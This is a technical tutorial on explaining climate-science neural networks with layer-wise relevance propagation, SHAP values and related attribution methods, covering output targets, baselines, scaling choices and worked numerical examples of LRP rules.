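# Explaining neural networks in climate science with layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP values

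## Neural networks on climate data and what it means to explain one

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP values are two methods for explaining a prediction of a neural network, a model that learns to turn inputs into outputs by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples. Both methods divide the prediction among the inputs. LRP passes the output value backwards through the network, while a SHAP value measures how much an input changes the output on average when it is added to different subsets of the other inputs. Climate scientists mostly give their networks maps, so they can also draw the shares of all grid points as a map. This attribution map shows how much each location contributed to the prediction.

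A common task in this field is to have a network identify the decade of a map of one year's temperature anomalies, the departures from the usual temperature at each place. In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) gave their network 22 outputs, one per decade, and trained it to spread a probability over them. A year can belong partly to a neighbouring decade. For example, 1984 counts as 0.9 of the decade centred on 1985 and 0.1 of the decade centred on 1975, and the weighted sum of the two centres gives back 1984. The year of a simulated map is already known, so scientists use the task to learn which regions the network relies on to identify the decade. These need not be the regions that warmed most, because a region that warms a little every decade, with small swings from year to year, can be a more reliable indicator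 than one with strong but erratic warming.

### What the data look like

In *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) repeated the dating task with yearly maps of air temperature two metres above the ground. Each map has 95 latitudes and 144 longitudes, or 13,680 inputs. They standardised the maps by subtracting the mean over the training maps at each grid point and dividing by the standard deviation at that point. A value of 0 is then an average year at that place, and +1 is a year one standard deviation warmer. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different regions on a common scale, since a rise of one degree is a large anomaly over a tropical ocean but a modest one in the Arctic.

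Other groups scale differently. Gastineau, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks*, subtracted the local average but divided each variable by one number for the whole globe, so regions with large swings keep large values. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used one mean and one standard deviation per variable over all places and days, so a scaled value of 0 is the variable's average over the whole dataset, which may be unusual at a given place. Some attribution methods measure contributions from zero, so with those methods the choice of scaling also determines what the explanation compares the map with.

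A network can take several variables at once, stacked as channels, as a colour photograph stacks red, green and blue. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour, from three channels: the east-west wind, the north-south wind and the water vapour in the air column. Gastineau and colleagues used four channels, including sea surface temperature and sea-level pressure, over 876 consecutive months. An attribution method returns a separate map for each channel.

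Observations are scarce by the standards of machine learning. Barnes and colleagues had complete observed temperature maps only for 1956 to 2018, which is 63 maps, and precipitation maps for 40 years. Scientists therefore train on simulations, and many use a climate ensemble, a set of runs of one climate model with the same forcing and slightly different starting states. Labe notes in *Research on Climate Signals and Explainable AI* that such ensembles supply enough data to train and test neural networks and to limit overfitting, which is when a network learns chance patterns in the training examples. Bommer and colleagues had 6,440 maps from 40 runs of 161 years each, and kept eight complete runs aside for testing.

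### Forced change and internal variability

The forced part of a climate record is the response to influences such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, changes in land use, volcanic eruptions and variations in sunlight. Internal variability arises within the climate system, from the chaotic flow of the atmosphere and ocean. Its largest source worldwide is the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, an irregular swing between warm and cool states of the tropical Pacific. A map of a single year always contains both the forced response and internal variability, and the two can have similar spatial patterns.

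All runs in a climate ensemble share the same forcing, but their internal swings fall at different times, so averaging the runs cancels most of the swings and leaves an estimate of the forced part. Subtracting that average from a single run leaves the run's internal variability. The real world provides only one run. Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)*, compared statistical and machine-learning methods that try to recover the forced part from a single record. They could check the methods on simulations, where the ensemble average gives the right answer.

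The dating task pushes a network towards the same separation. Two runs of the year 1990 have the same greenhouse gases and aerosols, but one may have an El Niño while the other does not. To date both correctly, a network has to rely on features the runs share. Barnes and colleagues made the task harder by using one run from each of 29 climate models, so the network also had to handle differences between models.

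A network trained on climate simulations learns the climate of the models. Gastineau and colleagues trained a network on ensembles from four climate models and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of five models. The network underestimated the warming of the model that warms most strongly. Wills and colleagues found that methods with similar skill on simulations gave a wide range of answers on the observed record. An attribution map can explain such a network perfectly and still highlight a region that matters only in simulations.

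### Three kinds of network

In a dense network every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Unit k multiplies the value aⱼ of each unit j below it by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products and a constant bₖ (the bias), and applies a function g to the sum:

aₖ = g(bₖ + Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼₖ)

A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final softmax step turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to one. Barnes and colleagues used two hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 20 ReLU units each. Each map enters the network as a list of 4,050 numbers, and the network's structure doesn't encode which grid points are neighbours. The first layer alone has 81,000 weights, while there are about 4,100 training maps. To limit overfitting, they added a penalty on large weights. The penalty also spreads the weight over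 neighbouring grid points, whose temperatures rise and fall together.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) preserves the grid structure of a map. Its filters are small blocks of weights that slide over the map and compute one weighted sum at each position, so the same weights apply to Australia and Greenland. The CNN of Bommer and colleagues has filters of 6 by 6 grid points that move two points at a time. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, and a dense layer produces the decade probabilities. Pooling affects any explanation that runs backwards through the network, because three of the four values in a block have no path to the output. Some CNNs, such as that of Gastineau and colleagues, return whole maps instead of a few scores. An attribution method explains a single number, called the output target, so the scientist has to choose one first, such as the score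 of one decade or the mean over one region.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues, 2022) uses one to assign places in the ocean to dynamical regimes. The distributions are normal, and the network learns their means and variances from the data. This roughly doubles the number of quantities to learn and the memory needed for training. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) aims to ease this burden. Drawing one value for every weight produces an ordinary network, here called a sampled network. Different draws give different predictions for the same input, and their spread indicates how uncertain the model is. The LRP formulas require a definite number for each weight,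 so Clare and colleagues explained many sampled networks and studied the range of the results.

A Bayesian neural network puts probability distributions on its weights, whatever type of layers it uses. Clare and colleagues used four dense layers of 24, 24, 16 and 16 units. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, puts distributions on the weights of both dense and convolutional layers. To forecast where storm clouds will form, *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses a Bayesian ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and averages 100 predictions.

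### Sensitivity and attribution

Let f(x) be the output target for a map x, and xᵢ the standardised anomaly at grid point i. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one gives the sensitivity at that point, meaning how fast the output changes when the anomaly there changes slightly and all others stay fixed. An attribution is a share of the prediction itself, measured against a baseline. The simplest way to compute one is input times gradient:

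attribution of input i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The difference is easy to see in linear regression, where the two quantities have different units. Barnes and colleagues compared their network with a regression that predicted the year directly, as a constant plus a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₄₀₅₀x₄₀₅₀. If the inputs are standardised anomalies, the coefficient aᵢ is a sensitivity, in years per standard deviation, and it is the same for every map. The product aᵢxᵢ is the number of years by which grid point i moved the predicted date of a particular map, compared with a map of average temperatures.

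Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, use the two-input function f = x₁ − x₂ as an example. At the point (1, −1), the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so raising the first input raises the output, and raising the second lowers it. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions of 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1. Together they account for the full output of 2, since f is 0 at the baseline (0, 0). If the inputs are temperature anomalies in two regions, the second region is colder than usual, and this raises the output. The same function at other inputs gives the following values.

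| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output f | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The attributions change with the input, but the gradient stays the same because it describes the function. At (1, 0) the second region has an average year and receives no attribution, although the output is as sensitive to it as before. The attribution is the relevant quantity for identifying which regions revealed the date. The gradient shows how the predicted date would change if a region were slightly warmer. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that weather forecasters have long computed such derivatives with adjoint models to see how a small change in today's state alters a forecast.

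Confusing the two leads to errors. A reader might take the attributions (1, 1) at the input (1, −1) to mean that more warmth in both regions would raise the output, but adding the same amount to both inputs leaves it at exactly 2. Hui and colleagues consider this a defect of attribution methods. They want an explanation to be a pattern that reproduces the prediction when added to the baseline, which (1, −1) does and (1, 1) does not. This standard is stricter than LRP and SHAP values are meant to meet, since they only divide the output among single inputs, but it is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know how to change the outcome.

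In a nonlinear network the gradient varies with the input, so input times gradient is an approximation. For f = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6 and the product is 18, but the output has risen by only 9 from its value at x = 0. Integrated gradients, a related method, multiplies the input by the average gradient between x = 0 and x = 3, which is 3, and gets 9. Higgs and colleagues also note that input times gradient implies a baseline of zero, because it approximates the difference between the prediction and the prediction for an all-zero input. For standardised inputs, the all-zero input is the average state, which may never actually occur in the climate.

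The gap between sensitivity and attribution is just as wide in larger tests. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated artificial sea surface temperature maps with 458 grid points and an output built as a sum of known contributions. They trained a dense network on the data and compared its explanations with the true contributions for 100,000 test maps. The gradient maps had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions, while input times gradient reached about 0.8. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast a chaotic system of three variables and compared gradients with attributions of the input-times-gradient type. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.02 with signs included and rose to as much as 0.35 with signs ignored, so two maps that highlight similar places can still show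 opposite directions for the effect.

### One prediction, many predictions, and readable models

The literature calls these calculations local explanations because each concerns a single input. A global explanation describes the behaviour of a model over many inputs. Averaging local maps can give a misleading global explanation. In the table, the attributions at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to zero for both input variables, although both variables mattered each time. Averaging absolute values gives 1 for each but loses the sign. The patterns that Barnes and colleagues found also change over time, so an average over 180 years would mix those of the 1940s with those of the 2080s. Other methods produce global explanations without starting from individual maps. Some search for the input pattern that most strongly produces a given class.

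LRP, SHAP values and the gradient are post-hoc methods, which scientists apply to a network after training. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression, whose coefficients can be inspected. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024), a review, makes the same division and notes that climate physics often values understanding above predictive performance. This seems to favour readable models, but they lose accuracy where the relation is nonlinear. On the artificial sea surface temperatures, linear regression explained 65% of the variance in the output, while the dense network explained more than 99%. The test function was deliberately nonlinear, so this result doesn't show how large the gap would be in real climate data, but it does show that a map of regression coefficients can miss nonlinear effects.

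A post-hoc explanation can be inaccurate even when the model is accurate, and a scientist cannot detect this by checking whether the explanation map looks physically sensible. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out that a network may use a strategy that seems odd to an expert, and that a map that seems right to the expert may not show the strategy the network uses.

Even a fully readable model can be misinterpreted. The same paper cites a finding by Kindermans and colleagues that the weights of a linear regression need not line up with the signal in the data. The function f = x₁ − x₂ is an example. Suppose the first region has forced warming of 1 plus an internal swing of 2, and the second region has only the swing. The input is (3, 2) and the output is 1, which is exactly the forced warming. The attributions are 3 and −2. The second region has no forced change, and its attribution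 is large and negative only because the function uses it to subtract the swing. A scientist who read the −2 as a sign of forced cooling there would be wrong about the climate, even though the model and its explanation are both correct.

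## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline to explain it against

The attributions of 3 and −2 in the last example depend on the baseline, the reference input that the analyst compared the year with. That baseline was (0, 0), a year with neither forced warming nor an internal swing. Another sensible baseline is (2, 2), a year with the same swing as the one being explained but no forced warming. The output there is also 0, so the attributions still add up to 1, but they are now 1 for the first region and 0 for the second. Changing only the baseline therefore removes the misleading −2.

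The meaning of an attribution map depends just as much on which output it explains and on whether the inputs are treated as single grid points or grouped into regions or whole variables.

### One number out of many

The output target can be one of the network's outputs or, as Higgs and colleagues note, any differentiable combination of them, such as a sum or a regional mean. Weather forecasters face the same choice with adjoint models and call the target a response function. Kleist and Morgan studied a poorly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast using several response functions, including the forecast error, the strength of the low-level cyclonic flow and the vertical motion of the air.

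Explaining a regional mean takes only one backward pass through the network, but the mean can hide effects that cancel out. If a warm patch of ocean raises the predicted rainfall by 1 mm in the northern half of a region and lowers it by 1 mm in the southern half, its attribution for the regional mean is zero. Explaining each output point separately would reveal both effects but would require as many explanations as there are points.

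### Class scores before and after softmax

A classifier's output for each class can be either the raw score or the probability that softmax computes from all the scores. For example, a network might decide between the 1990s and the 2000s from the anomalies x₁ and x₂ of two regions. Its score is 3x₁ + x₂ for the 2000s and 3x₁ − x₂ for the 1990s. For the input (1, 1), the scores are 4 and 2, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Input times gradient gives the following attributions.

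| Output target | Value | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 2000s | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the 2000s | 0.88 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Score of the 2000s minus score of the 1990s | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Region 1 has the largest attribution for the raw score, yet it doesn't help to choose between the decades, because it raises both scores equally. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general relation. With z for the scores and p for the probabilities, the gradient of the probability of class c is

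∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

The term in brackets is the gradient of the class's score minus the probability-weighted average of all the scores' gradients. An input that raises every score by the same amount therefore has no effect on the probability.

Two networks can produce identical probabilities and still have different maps for their raw scores, because adding the same function of the input to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier, altered so that every score depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, but the maps for the raw scores were badly distorted. LRP has the same weakness. The alteration was deliberate, but ordinary training does little to prevent such a shared term, because the loss depends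 only on the probabilities.

Probabilities are hard to explain with gradients when the network is almost certain, because p_c is then close to 1 and its gradient is close to zero everywhere. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend the probability as a target, but suggest the raw score for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Integrated gradients largely avoids the problem because it averages gradients along a path from the baseline. In the example, it would give region 2 an attribution of 0.38, the full rise in probability from 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0). Explaining the difference between two scores also avoids the problem, because the difference doesn't flatten when the network is certain. Taking the difference cancels any term common to all scores.

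For Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the gradients at a late layer of a CNN, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's map and those of the other classes. The weights are largest for classes to which the network gives high probabilities, which in the dating task will mostly be the neighbouring decades. A warm tropical ocean might raise the scores of all late decades and so stand out in the raw-score map of the 2040s. The probability map would mainly show what separates the 2040s from the 2030s and 2050s. Either map might be useful to a scientist, but the two can look very different.

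### Classification and regression

In earlier work, Barnes and colleagues trained a network to predict the year as one continuous number, a regression task. They then switched to decade probabilities because LRP had been developed for classifiers. Bommer and colleagues trained their networks on decade probabilities and converted the probabilities back into a year only to measure accuracy.

As a result, accuracy is measured in years, but the explanation concerns one decade. Barnes and colleagues propagated only the output of the most probable decade. A perfect prediction for 1992 gives the 1990s a probability of 0.7 and the 1980s 0.3. For 1998, the 1990s again get 0.7, but the other 0.3 goes to the 2000s. The relevance maps of the two years differ because the inputs activate different units, but both explain the same output with the same value. Neither explains why the network dated one input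 map six years after the other. Barnes and colleagues also propagated each probability separately and summed the relevance maps, and reached similar conclusions. To explain the date, an analyst could use the converted year as the output target. With integrated gradients or SHAP values, the attributions would then be in years and add up to the difference between the predicted year and the year predicted for the baseline.

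LRP can also be applied to regression models, but they need an explicit reference value. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that a classifier comes with a natural contrast, such as cat or not cat. A predicted temperature has no such boundary, so the user has to choose the value to compare it with. An advantage of regression is that the attributions can have the unit of the prediction, provided that they add up to the difference from the reference.

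Their example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, where the price is the higher bid. Relative to a price of 0, each bidder is credited with roughly half of the 1,100. If the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, the relevant question is why the price exceeded 1,000, and only the higher bidder contributed to that. Letzgus and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, a reference age of 10 gave large attributions to all facial features, while a reference age of 80 singled out the area around the eyes. Moving the reference closer to the prediction shifts the explanation from mostly coarse differences to finer detail.

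Subtracting the reference value from the output barely changes an LRP map, because it only changes the constant in the last layer, and LRP usually treats such constants as unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues instead rewrote the last layers so that the network computes the difference from the reference. On five small datasets, the error of the resulting maps, measured against exact SHAP values, was over 22% lower than when they rescaled the original maps.

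### Four baselines for one temperature map

Integrated gradients and SHAP values need a baseline input. A reference output such as 14 °C does not specify one, because many different temperature maps could produce it. The attributions depend on the baseline even for a linear model without a constant. If the output is the sum of wᵢxᵢ and the baseline is b, the attribution of input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which equals the familiar wᵢxᵢ only when b is zero.

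Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters in a climate task. They used 80 runs of the climate model CESM2 from 1850 to 2100, with a scenario of rising greenhouse gas emissions after 2014. They trained a small dense network on 70 of the runs. Its input was a map of one year's surface air temperature from one run, with 10,512 grid points. Its target was the forced global mean temperature of that year, estimated as the average over all 80 runs. The network had two hidden layers of eight and five ReLU units and a single output, and its average error on the other ten runs was 0.068 °C.

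They then explained one prediction, for 2022 in one run. The network estimated 15.4 °C, almost exactly the true value. They computed integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates SHAP values for neural networks, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Question | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
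| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

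The Himalayas are among the most important regions in the comparison with 1850–1880 but contribute little in the comparison with zero. The opposite is true of much of the deep tropics. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the map for the zero baseline as a sign that the network had learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0 °C. This interpretation is generous, since the training data contained no map resembling a planet at 0 °C. The tropics are also the regions furthest above zero, which makes the factor xᵢ − bᵢ large there.

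The 2025 baseline is more informative about what the network learned. That year had a strong El Niño in this run, so the two maps differ greatly in the eastern tropical Pacific. The attributions there are nevertheless small, so the network's output hardly responds to the difference. This is good evidence that the network treats El Niño as internal variability. The Arctic also contributes little in the comparisons with 1850–1880 and 2070–2100, although it warms strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that its large year-to-year swings make it an unreliable indicator, but they did not test this.

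The two attribution methods gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, probably because the task is close to linear. Repeating the analysis with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results. The test covers only one year of one run, but the formula for a linear model already implies that attributions depend on the baseline. An analyst who compares two methods with different baselines may therefore mistake the effect of the baseline for a disagreement between the methods.

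### Zero as climatology, and hidden baselines

The inputs in this experiment were temperatures in degrees Celsius, so the zero baseline represented a planet at 0 °C everywhere, which is physically impossible. With standardised inputs, the zero baseline is the mean climate, or climatology, of the data used for scaling, so it depends on the period those data cover. Bommer and colleagues computed their averages from simulations of 1920 to 2080, which include decades of future warming. A hypothetical grid point might average 14 °C in the 1920s, 18 °C in the 2070s and 16 °C over the whole period. A year with 16 °C there has a standardised value of zero and, against the zero baseline, an attribution of zero, although it is two degrees warmer than the 1920s. To compare with the 1920s instead, the analyst can scale the 1920s average map in the same way as the other inputs and use it as the baseline.

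LRP also has an implicit baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues say that, like input times gradient, it uses a baseline of zero unless the analyst modifies it, as Letzgus and colleagues did. Their description is a simplification, because the implicit baseline depends on the propagation rule.

With either method, an input of exactly zero gets no attribution, which can matter in the dating task. Barnes and colleagues found that their network relied on eastern China to date maps from around 2000, because pollution had held back warming there while other regions warmed. If such a region were exactly at its average, input times gradient would give it no attribution, although its lack of warming helps to date the map.

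For classification, Mamalakis and colleagues recommend a single baseline for which the network considers all classes equally likely. The zero map may not meet this condition in the dating task. It is the average of 161 years of a warming climate, so it looks like a year from somewhere in the middle of the record, and the network may assign it to a particular decade with some confidence. The analyst can check by running the baseline through the network. A single baseline also doesn't suit every question about ordered classes. To find out why the network chose the 2010s over the 1990s, the analyst could use the average map of the 1990s as the baseline.

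Because the mean climate may never occur, Higgs and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the climatology for the calendar day, a reference forecast or another member of a climate ensemble. The baseline for SHAP values can also be a set of maps, in which case the attributions add up to the difference between the explained prediction and the average prediction for the set. The choice of set also affects the attributions. In a test on a simple chaotic system, SHAP values resembled the gradient when the set contained states close to the explained one.

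### Grid points, regions and variables

If attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, an analyst can sum them over any region and get a total in the same unit as the prediction. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the total for North America would be its share of the 1.3 °C, which is how much North American temperatures raised the network's estimate of global warming, not how much North America warmed. Regional totals are also easier to compare between grids, since the values at single points tend to shrink as a grid becomes finer.

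Adding up the SHAP values of the inputs in a region can give a different result from treating the region as one input from the start. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three inputs are present, so each has a SHAP value of 1/3, and the first two add up to 2/3. If the analyst combines the first two into one input before the calculation, the combined input gets 1/2. Both results are valid, but they divide the credit among different units.

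Grouping inputs first helps with climate data because neighbouring grid points vary together. Replacing one point with its baseline value while its neighbours keep their original values can create an unrealistic input, and replacing a whole region reduces this problem. Higgs and colleagues recommend groups that make physical sense, such as a weather front or a set of closely coupled variables. With tabular data, analysts can remove redundant inputs instead. In a study of monsoon low-pressure systems, Hunt and Turner dropped inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more.

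Attributions can also be computed for whole variables or datasets. Hunt and Harrison reconstructed five centuries of monsoon rainfall from records of past climate and computed the influence of each record on the predicted rainfall at every grid point. Each location on the resulting map is a place where the network predicted rainfall, but a reader used to attribution maps could easily mistake it for a place that supplied evidence for the prediction.

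### Lost signs and averaged maps

Combining attributions without their signs removes information that a regression usually needs. If three regions contribute 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2 °C, the total is 1.3 °C. Summing the absolute values gives 1.7 °C, which doesn't correspond to any prediction, and makes the region that lowered the estimate look like a small contributor to the warming. Some LRP rules pass on only positive contributions, so their maps omit the opposing evidence. That can be acceptable for a class score, when the aim is to find evidence for the class, but Higgs and colleagues advise against such rules for regression targets that can rise or fall.

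Averaging many maps reduces noise, but the result depends on which maps are included. Barnes and colleagues included only predictions within two years of the truth. Their average for 2015 uses 60 of the 145 maps from 2013 to 2017 in their 29 simulations. It therefore shows what the network relied on when its predictions were accurate, which may differ from what caused its mistakes. The number of accurate predictions generally grew over time, so the averages for early decades use fewer maps. The most probable decade can also differ between maps from neighbouring years, and averaging those maps mixes explanations of different outputs.

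Barnes and colleagues converted relevance to percentiles within each map to follow single regions through time. Percentiles make maps with different total relevance comparable, but they show only rank, so a region can fall because others became more relevant, even if its own relevance did not change. Barnes and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting a region's changing relevance as its climate response.

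### A procedure for making the choices

1. Write down the scientific question as a comparison, such as "Which regions made the network's estimate for 2022 higher than for 1850–1880?" If the question is how the output would change if a region warmed slightly, compute a gradient instead.
2. Choose the output target that matches the question. For a continuous quantity, use the output itself or a regional mean. For a class, use the difference between two scores if the question names a rival class, and the probability if the rivals are all the other classes.
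3. Choose a baseline that represents the other side of the comparison, and run it through the network. If the output for the baseline is not what the question assumes, change the baseline. With LRP or input times gradient, work out what an input of zero means after scaling.
4. Choose the groups before looking at the maps, preferably regions or variables that vary together. Keep the signs, and average only maps that share a target and a baseline.
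5. Report the target (including whether it comes before or after softmax), the scaling and its reference period, the baseline and the network's output for it, the groups, any LRP rules, and how many maps went into each average and why. Also report the sum of the attributions next to the difference in output that they should explain, since a large gap means that the map leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

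## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation

After choosing the output target and the scaling, an analyst who uses LRP has to choose a propagation rule, the formula by which LRP divides a unit's relevance among the units below it. Two common rules can give the same grid point attributions of opposite sign for the same prediction. The algorithm around the rule stays the same:

1. Run the map through the trained network and store the value aⱼ of every unit. For a Bayesian network, run one sampled network at a time, as in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020).
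2. Give the output target a relevance equal to its value, usually the class score before softmax, and give the other outputs a relevance of zero.
3. Go down one layer. Divide the relevance Rₖ of each unit k among the units j that feed into it, and add up what each unit j receives from the units above.
4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the inputs, and draw the values at the grid points as a map.

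The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, as Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Explaining several outputs takes one pass for each.

Most rules divide relevance according to the contributions zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, the products that the lower units add to the sum of unit k. With the bias, this sum is zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ zⱼₖ. The simplest rule is the z rule, also known as LRP-0:

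Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

In a network without biases, each unit's shares add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance as the output. This property is called conservation.

### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 4
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = 1
- output = h₁ − 2h₂ = 2

The output starts with a relevance of 2. It receives contributions of 4 from h₁ and −2 from h₂, which add up to 2. The z rule therefore gives h₁ a relevance of 4/2 × 2 = 4 and h₂ a relevance of −2/2 × 2 = −2. The next step divides these two values among the inputs.

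| Input | Share from h₁ | Share from h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | −1/1 × (−2) = 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | 2/4 × 4 = 2 | 2/1 × (−2) = −4 | −2 |

The attributions are (4, −2), which add up to the output of 2. Half of x₁'s attribution comes through h₂, a unit that lowers the output. Because x₁ reduces h₂, it raises the output along this path too.

### What biases and stabilisers absorb

Suppose that h₁ also has a bias of −1, so that its value is 3 and the output is 1. The z rule still gives the inputs (4, −2), which sum to 2 instead of 1. The difference of −1 is the bias's share, which the rule assigns to no input. Samek and colleagues require conservation only approximately, because an explanation may be unable to assign elements such as biases to the inputs. In a network that predicts the year of a map, the biases can account for most of the output, because the network must still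 predict a year when every input is zero, as in a map of average temperatures.

Published versions of the z rule differ in whether the denominator includes the bias. Mamalakis and colleagues include it, as above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) leaves it out, which spreads the bias's share of the relevance over the inputs and makes conservation exact. In the example, the attributions then become (3.5, −2.5), which sum to 1.

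The z rule also becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.99, its sum is 0.01, and the two inputs get 500 and −499 times its relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator to prevent this:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

With ε = 0.1, this unit passes on only 9% of its relevance, while a unit with a sum of 4 passes on 98%, and the stabiliser absorbs the rest. A large ε therefore suppresses weakly activated units as well as preventing division by zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, and Higgs and colleagues used 0.1 for their small forecasting network. The sign term keeps the stabiliser from pushing a negative sum towards zero. In a ReLU network this mainly matters at the output, because hidden units with negative sums have a value of zero and receive no relevance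 under this rule.

### Why the z rule equals input times gradient

Both hidden units are active near the input (1, 2), so the output there is 2x₁ + x₂ − 2(−x₁ + x₂) = 4x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (4, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (4, −2), the same relevances as the z rule.

This holds for every ReLU network. Write the relevance of a unit as its value times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. At the output the relevance equals the value, so the factor is 1. Inserting this form into the z rule shows that the units below have the same form, with the factor

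cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · cₖ

Backpropagation computes the gradient with almost the same formula:

∂f/∂aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · g′(zₖ) · ∂f/∂aₖ

The only difference is that LRP uses the ratio aₖ/zₖ where the gradient uses the slope g′(zₖ) of the activation function. For an active ReLU unit, aₖ = zₖ, so the ratio and the slope are both 1. For an inactive unit, both are 0. The factors therefore equal the gradient in every layer, and the relevance of input i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The proof requires the bias in the denominator. The proof also covers max pooling, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie*.

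The proof fails for tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, because its ratio of output to input differs from its slope. At a sum of 2, the ratio tanh(2)/2 is 0.48, but the slope is only 0.07. For a single unit tanh(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs equal to 1, the z rule gives (0.48, 0.48), which adds up to the output of 0.96. Input times gradient gives (0.07, 0.07), which adds up to less than a sixth of the output. The ratio is the average slope between 0 and the unit's sum, so the z rule still assigns relevance to the inputs of a saturated unit whose gradient is close to zero.

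In ReLU networks, the z rule shares the gradient's weaknesses. The gradient of a deep ReLU network changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs and looks increasingly like random noise as layers are added, an effect known as gradient shattering. The z-rule map was too noisy to interpret for Mamalakis and colleagues' atmospheric-river CNN, which has eight convolutional layers.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

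The alpha-beta rule separates the contributions that raise a unit's sum (zⱼₖ⁺) from those that lower it (zⱼₖ⁻). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives it in this form:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Positive and negative contributions can't cancel in a denominator, so the division is stable. The most common choice is α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which ignores negative contributions. Another common setting is α = 2 and β = 1. The formula assumes a unit receives contributions of both signs. With α = 2, a unit with only positive contributions, such as h₁, would pass on twice its relevance.

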